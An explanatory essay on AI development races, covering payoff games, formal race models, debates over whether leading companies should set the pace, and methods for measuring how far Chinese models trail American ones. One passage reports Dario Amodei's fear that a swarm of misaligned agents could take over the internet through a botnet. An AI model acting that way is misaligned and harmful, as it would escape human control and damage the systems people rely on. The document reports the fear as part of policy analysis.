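In her model of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units, for a net gain of 9. If the other player builds, a player who also builds loses 1 unit instead of 10. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

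Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. The chance is the same whether one or both build. She works out the results for a 50% chance, and the other rows here apply her rules to other probabilities.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Rival builds, you build | Rival builds, you stop | Rival stops, you build | Rival stops, you stop | Your best choice |
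|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | −10 | +7 | 0 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 50% | −6 | −10 | −1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10.5 | −10 | −10 | 0 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

With these numbers, if the rival is building, stopping is your best choice only when the chance of destruction is above 90%. Your decision no longer affects whether the world survives, and building protects your 10 units only if it does. At a 90% chance of destruction, that protection is worth 1 unit on average, which is exactly what you give up by building.

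The 90% figure depends on some harsh assumptions. Grace's game treats losing to a rival as equal to destruction. If losing meant a loss of only 2 units, stopping would be best above 50%. And if each builder added its own independent risk, the original threshold would fall from 90% to about 68%, because your decision to build would make destruction more likely. In a later essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Grace makes the basic point more simply, arguing that one side can win an ordinary arms race but the AI itself may win this one.

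The simple game leaves out the companies' main claim, that a careful winner is safer than a careless one. A more complicated model in Grace's 2022 essay includes it. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and part of its safety work helps the other player. In her example, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and half of the careful player's safety work carries over to the rival. If the careful player puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero.

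That is still its best choice in the model, because the rival then wins with half of the full safety effort instead of none. If half the effort halves the risk, the chance of doom falls to 3.5%. But if the rival ignored the research, the careful player would have given up the race for nothing. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good. She uses them to show that, with plausible numbers, either racing or slowing down can be the better choice.

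She also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to get everyone to stop. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody would gain from eating it. If building advanced AI would probably kill the builder, good information might be enough to stop most people. Grace adds that countries have mostly avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement, and that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades while the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

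These examples won't persuade a developer who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, since building is the better choice in the table at those odds. So Grace and an AI company may disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, even when they seem to be arguing about rivals. But Grace has a good answer to Bessent's remark about China. If America would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose a joint slowdown and expect America to accept.

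### How racing can create a race

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall about AI races, argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They write mostly about countries, but much of their argument also applies to companies.

If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer is prepared to stop. Some dangers would remain even if alignment succeeded. A government could use an obedient AI to dominate other countries, or a country that was losing the race could start a war to avoid being dominated. Laws and treaties to prevent these outcomes take time to negotiate, and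 faster AI research leaves less time for that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a payoff game. At first, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, leaving the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper then makes three changes:

- If both race, each gets 1 point instead of 2, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit.
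- A country that races alone gets 3 points instead of 4, because it may not gain enough of an advantage to dominate anyone.
- If neither races, each gets 5 points instead of 3, because they can cooperate on safety.

Each country now does best by holding back if the other does too. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the argument needs the third change, because without it racing would never be worse than holding back. Even with all three changes, a country whose rival races gets 1 point for racing and 0 for holding back.

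Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any rival is certain to race, and take no position on what to do if one were. They warn that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. If the United States races because it expects China to, it gives China more reason to race and can make its own prediction come true. The United States has overestimated a rival before, in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

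In 2025, they didn't think the two countries were racing to AGI yet. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. That is much harder to say of the American companies, which are plainly competing with each other. These companies can also benefit from talk of a race with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that such talk makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic.

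### Did safety-minded founders start it?

Another charge is that the people most worried about AI did a lot to speed it up. Before co-founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should make its language models bigger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He wanted GPT-3 to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually.

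In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The paper helped OpenAI plan GPT-3, but competitors could read it too. GPT-3 attracted interest at Google, at Meta and in China, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 persuaded executives there to spend heavily. Amodei's plan, much like the second view, had been to get ahead and then use the time for safety. OpenAI did get ahead, but its success attracted competitors, which left it less time.

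Defenders reply that the rivals existed anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and DeepMind was already trying to build AGI. But Hao reports that Google's leaders didn't adopt a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. OpenAI therefore probably made the race start sooner, though nobody can know by how much. This is a reason to distrust the founders' predictions about the effects of their own speed. It matters less for what Anthropic should do now, because Google would stay in the race even if Anthropic quit.

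Another reply, from Anthropic, is that safety research needs frontier models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are very informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

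If he is right, alignment researchers lost little from the rapid progress before 2023. Governments still lost time to prepare, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider just as important. The argument is also a stronger reason to have access to a frontier model than to build the next one. A company could stop training larger models and spend years studying the one it has, although its findings would gradually become less relevant to its rivals' systems.

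The remaining defence is that outsiders have less influence over policy and over other developers. Grace is sceptical, because if advanced AI is misaligned by default, the good intentions of whoever switches it on matter little. But she also guesses that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders of the danger would slow AI down considerably, and she says she would still give up a lot to be present when decisions are made.

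### Should the company in front set the pace?

Amodei's essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Within days, Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race and shouldn't be designing its rules. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by making its competitors adopt practices it already follows.

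Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf says those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks the evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, he expects the evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

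In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter published the same day, Karpf (2026) suggests making companies liable when their products hack websites. He thinks strict enforcement would make them slow down on their own. But a week earlier, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) had written that sensible AI regulation would never come from the Trump administration, so his alternative to Amodei's plan depends on enforcement that he doesn't expect from the current government. For the time being, he would rather slow the industry by opposing new data centres.

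Other commentators share some of his suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that calls for a slower pace may be sincere, but says that it would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

Amodei wants government rules as well as self-regulation. In his essay, he calls on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies and says some limits on speed will need government support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that a second essay lays out five things AI legislation should include. This doesn't answer Karpf's complaint that Anthropic favours rules that suit it, but Karpf hasn't shown that rivals would slow down if Anthropic did. He writes that each company's leader believes humanity's fate depends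 on his company being first, which is a reason to expect the others to continue. A rule that applied to every company and was written by someone other than Anthropic would meet most of his objection and still give everyone more time for safety.

### What if being first matters less?

A separate group of sceptics doubts that a lead of a few months matters much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than treating it as a separate, superintelligent species.

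The argument is about how slowly people adopt new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. People start using the product, and eventually they change how they work to suit it. A better model does little to speed up the last two stages, which depend on habits, training, regulation and money.

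Suppose hospitals take ten years to reorganise around a new kind of AI. If one company is six months ahead, most hospitals won't have chosen a supplier by the time its rival offers an equally good model. A careless rival that sold first would also reach few patients in its first months, so people would have a chance to notice faults. A short lead may matter little for armies too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

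Rapid progress in AI models doesn't by itself refute this view, because even a very capable model can take years to change how a hospital works. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people drawn to the view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it.

The view is weaker where AI can have effects without customers adopting it, as when a company uses it internally. Amodei writes that AI's help with AI research has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could happen without anyone adopting the agents. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes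 AI a normal technology. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that six months will decide who supplies the world's hospitals, but it offers little protection against automated research or cyberattacks.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How long is the lead? A company that is a year ahead can try a long pause on its own, but one that is three weeks ahead can't.
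- How quickly do followers catch up? If they depend on copying the leader, they will slow down when it does.
- Will automated AI research widen the gap? If it will, a small lead could soon become a large one, and giving it up would cost more.
- Are the followers really less careful? If they aren't, the leader has much less reason to stay in front.
- Do leaders spend their lead on safety? If they only use it to go faster, having a careful company in front achieves little.

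## What race models say about leads and safety

Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of AI races. The models contain almost no data about real companies, so they can't establish how likely a race is to end badly. They are useful for working out what follows from an assumption, such as how much a lead of a given size improves safety, or how much one company achieves by slowing down alone.

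### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most later ones cite. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome, because no other team builds an AI.

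A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. The runner-up wins if the leader's safety minus its own is greater than Δ. This has the same form as the condition for months of delay, s₁ − s₂ > L, but now the runner-up has a reason to choose one level of safety over another. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

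- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To do this it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is also the chance that its AI works, so it expects about s − Δ.

The runner-up is indifferent when s(1 − e) = s − Δ, which simplifies to:

**s = Δ/e**

If the leader is any safer than this, the runner-up overtakes it. The leader therefore chooses exactly this level of safety, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

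With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it lets the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

In this version of the model, the leader always deploys first, but it cuts its own safety precautions to do so. A rival can therefore make the world less safe without deploying anything.

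The result also depends on the teams being unable to make binding promises. Suppose there are only two teams, and the leader in the example could commit to total safety before the runner-up chose. The runner-up would need to cut its safety only to about 0.8 to win, so the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. It would cut no further because it fears a disaster as much as the leader does. A runner-up that took no precautions would make a disaster certain.

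A lead of 0.2 here means that the runner-up has to give up 0.2 of safety to draw level. To convert this into months, you would need to know how long the safety work takes.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1, calculated from their formulas.

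| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, adding teams makes a disaster more likely because the top two are usually closer in capability. The average lead is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five.

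More information also makes a disaster more likely in this table. A leader that knows its rival is just behind will cut safety precautions sharply to stay ahead. A team with no information can't tell a close race from an easy one, so it takes the same precautions in both.

However, adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu) finds that a race is usually less risky when capabilities are public than when each competitor knows only its own, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less. This does not hold when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

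### Whose carelessness matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, whereas *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that any developer's can. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone.

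In Polborn's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted system. A developer that is more careful than its loosest rival makes nobody safer and is less likely to win. So every developer loosens its restrictions to match the loosest, even those that care much less about winning. How reckless they all become depends on the developer that most wants to win. If Polborn is right about where the danger comes from, a company achieves nothing by being careful alone.

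If developers value winning less than they fear a catastrophe, adding competitors can make the race in Polborn's model safer, and a race between two is the most dangerous. In a crowded field, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins. If developers value winning more than they fear a catastrophe, three can be more reckless than two. A new competitor might also want to win more than the others do, which would give them a reason to match it.

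Polborn later reached the opposite conclusion about the number of companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

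In an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda gives the same explanation as Grace's arms-race game, that staying out doesn't protect a company from a rival's catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter companies from unsafe deployment.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always increase the danger. When there are only a few companies, extra resources can give each one enough for both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make a race between a few companies more dangerous. According to the article, a company can also help by credibly committing to go slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too.

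### What one company achieves by slowing down

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three equally advanced companies. They start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. When they race, they put 50% of that power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and finish in 18 months.

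Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in capability. The total danger at any moment is:

**(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−safety knowledge)**

The last term shrinks as researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts both the step hazard and the state hazard to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. If a company pauses, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues, because people are still using the existing model. Slowing down reduces the overall risk only if the extra knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months of exposure raise it.

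The three companies race because finishing early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. If all three finish together, each has a one-in-three chance. A company that finishes a year before the other two has a 55% chance, but a one-month head start raises its chance only to about 35%. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three companies' stakes, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

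Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets every company's research share at the level that maximises their combined profits, which is 0.06% of computing power. The companies then take 69 months to finish, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. Research nearly halts at first, but computing power doubles every six months, so by the end 0.06% is more than the companies' entire computing power at the start. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the risk would be 47%.

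The table shows what happens if only one company slows down.

| Research share of the company that slows | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if only it slows | Risk if all three slow to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that slows to 0.06% on its own achieves 27% of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a common rule would. If these numbers were right, that would still cut the risk by 18 percentage points, a very large benefit.

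Most of the benefit comes from assuming that the company, like each of its two rivals, creates a third of the danger when they all race. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, so their decision to slow down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. In Polborn's model, where only the least careful developer matters, the other 14 points would disappear.

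By Gan's formulas, slowing down also cuts the company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. Its rivals finish after about 20 months, four years before it does. Less careful rivals do deploy first in this case, but the world is safer than if the company had kept racing.

Gan finds that when one company slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is large compared with the rest of each company's value, but speed up if the prize is small. Gan's main example is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, where a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals. The response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect therefore depends on the size of the prize.

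Spending more on safety doesn't remove the reason to race either. If all three companies raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, won't slow the race.

If every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead by rushing, which might remove the reason to race. In the model, all three would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, two teams that are level take no precautions, because either could win by cutting its safety a little more. Being level is therefore safe only if nobody can pull ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so much of the reason to race would remain.

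### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan borrowed or assumed these figures rather than estimating them from companies' behaviour. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and that state and step hazard each contribute half of the danger. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes up the last three months at full speed.

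Gan set the advantage of finishing early at the value that makes companies in the model choose the 50% research share. The model therefore can't show that competition makes companies race this fast, because Gan assumed that speed.

Gan repeats the main comparison with a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75% case. Gan calculates the effect of one company slowing alone only for the 75% case. If the other two carried on as before, the same method would put the risk at about 18.5% in the 25% case. Slowing alone would achieve a similar fraction of the common rule's reduction in both cases, but the reduction would be much smaller in the 25% case.

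Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are only 5% to 10%. Gan's method of fitting the model fails when the risk is below about 12%, because no advantage from finishing early would then make the companies prefer a research share of 50%.

The model's largest limitation for studying leads is that all three companies start level. Each company also chooses one research share and keeps it, so the model can't represent Irving's proposal that a leader slow down for two months and then resume. The 57% figure is for a company that starts without a lead and restrains itself permanently.

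### When rivals slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about their profits and can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

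The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race:

- If the danger is low, both companies race. They can't keep to a safe pace together, because either would gain by breaking away.
- If the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
- If the danger is high, pacing is stable but constant racing isn't. A company can then gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

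A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. Pacing becomes stable when the danger reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies become willing to pace at much lower levels of danger.

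In this model, a leader may deliberately give up its lead so that its rival will also slow down. The leader advances only as fast as safety knowledge does while the follower races to catch up, and once they are level, both continue at the safe pace. In the second view, by contrast, the leader uses its lead to work on safety but tries to stay in front.

The exchange is worthwhile only if the follower does slow down. In one example, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it waits for a rival that never stops racing and then races too. That small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking leader keep racing. If capability is already far beyond safety knowledge, the leader races anyway, because waiting would take too long.

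*The IAEA Solution* describes a different exchange, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether this exchange prevents a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Secrecy makes it harder for companies to keep to an agreed safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each company's new models stay secret for a fixed period before release. A company that breaks the agreement can then race for that whole period before its rival finds out. If safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed and models stay secret for six months, the company that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of progress at top speed. At moderate levels of danger, companies keep to the safe pace only if the secret period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding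 outside evaluators in the companies could shorten it.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about each other. But their teams choose a level of safety once and can't react afterwards, so they can only use information about each other to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to the safe pace. Real companies release new models often and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies can react to each other is probably more realistic.

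### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They each earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

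A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

People chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be more careful at 90%. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference. People's choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played the race.

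The finding about falling behind comes from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance. The clearest pattern in them is that players copied their opponents. In a simple analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, among players whose own last choice was safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

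The evidence about position is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again. At most, the data suggest that falling behind tempts careful players to start taking risks. The paper's title implies that falling behind drives unsafe choices in general, which the data don't show.

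The experiment is also poor evidence about companies. People were playing a short game for a few pounds, and every pair faced the same competition, so there was no comparison group without a rival. The rules also encouraged players who were behind to be reckless. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could choose the unsafe option and earn more in every round without any risk. A company that is behind can still cause a disaster and suffer from it, so it has a reason for caution that these players didn't have.

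## How far behind the followers are

In a race model, the modeller chooses the size of the lead. For real companies, researchers estimate it by giving many AI models the same tests and comparing the scores. Their estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models five weeks to nine months behind the best American ones. Most of that range comes from differences in method. The estimates cover only models that companies have released or announced, so a company may be further ahead with a model it keeps to itself.

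### Points and months

You can measure the gap between two developers in points, by comparing their models' scores on the same date, or in months, by comparing when they reached the same score. Only the gap in months is the kind of lead that determines who deploys first. The gap in points is easier to measure and often appears in headlines.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes an example from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. In March, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, and Stanford concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The two scores were 1,503 and 1,464. They are Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and they come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The expected result depends only on the difference between the ratings:

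**leader's share of the votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))**

A difference of 39 points means people preferred the American model about 56% of the time. How many months ahead it was depends on how fast the best American rating had been rising. At 39 points a month, the lead would be about a month, and at 39 points a year, it would be about a year.

The percentage means even less than the points, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. If you added 1,000 to every rating, the ratings would fit the votes equally well, but the American advantage would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

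Bloomberg Intelligence also reports the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives its figures as 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, according to China Daily, the figure was about 3%. An average gap over many tests can shrink because the follower is catching up, but also because both models are close to full marks on more of the tests. In one set of tests from the spring, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics exam on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a shortfall of 3%. On a harder programming test the scores were 44% and 78%, a shortfall of 44%.

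The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale that has no maximum and adjusts for their difficulty. To convert ECI points into months, you need to know how fast the models are improving. A gap of 10 points is 8 months at 15 points a year, but less than 5 months at 25. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated in July that OpenAI was improving by 14.3 points a year and Anthropic by 25. Anthropic's rate drops to 18.1 if you leave out Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations.

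The length of a lead in months also depends on whose speed you use. Suppose the leader improves by 25 points a year, the follower improves by 15, and they are 10 points apart. The leader was at the follower's present level 4.8 months ago, which is the backward-looking gap. The follower will reach the leader's present level in 8 months, which is the forward-looking gap. Most published estimates are backward-looking because measuring that gap doesn't require a forecast, but a company deciding how long it can hold back its newest model needs the forward-looking gap.

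Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. It compares those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. That step took OpenAI eight and a half months, so a follower moving at the same speed would need about that long, rather than four months, to reach the current frontier.

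### How researchers count the months

The usual way to measure the gap is to pick a benchmark score and count the days between the first leading model to reach it and the first follower to do so. A single score could be misleading, so careful researchers repeat the count at a series of thresholds on each benchmark, perhaps every five percentage points.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. For any threshold that these were the first closed and first open models to pass, the gap is 130 days, or 4.3 months. The researcher records it as the gap in January 2025, when R1 closed it. Dating gaps this way makes the latest figure comparable with older ones, but it leaves out every threshold that no follower has passed yet.

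The method gives the wrong dates if the testers never tried the model that passed a threshold first. The first model they recorded passing may also have had a lucky run. Since testers usually try more closed models than open ones, luck tends to make closed models seem to pass earlier, which makes the gap look longer.

Tiny differences in score can also move the date when a follower catches up by months. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150.00 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89 in November, a difference nobody using the two models would notice. But if catching up requires an equal score, Anthropic didn't catch up with GPT-5 until it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5.

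Researchers also have to decide which release counts as first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a model with a similar ECI score, to everyone on 9 June. Any follower that reaches that score will be two months further behind if researchers count from April instead of June.

Estimates may also differ because they define catching up differently. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind o1-preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used a different set of tests, on which the original R1 fell 12 points short. By their count, open models did not catch up until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

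Finally, the gap is smallest on the day a record-setting open model is released, and it grows daily until the next one. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka found that it matched a model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days. If the next record-setting open model arrives 100 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap will have reached 164 days by then, averaging 114 over the period.

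### Several gaps for the same model

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

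| How the gap was measured | Kimi K3's gap |
|---|---|
| Votes on front-end coding (Arena) | None, since it came first |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days, or about 3.1 months |
| ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, compared using trend lines | 6.1 months |

The 95-day figure comes from Raschka, and the other gaps in months come from scaling01. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes both the Intelligence Index and the Progress Index, but the same model is about one and a half months behind on the first and about three months behind on the second. Raschka chose the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. He also counts to the day people could download the weights, which Moonshot had planned for 11 days after the announcement.

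scaling01 prefers the ECI because 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems. On this view, the Intelligence Index is a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Kimi K3 was weaker outside its specialities. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 were about images or agent tasks and none were about hacking, biology or chemistry.

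The trend-line estimate of the lag is longer because it compares the two countries' overall trends instead of their latest releases. This keeps one lucky release from determining the estimate, but it would also hide a real acceleration if Kimi K3 was the start of one.

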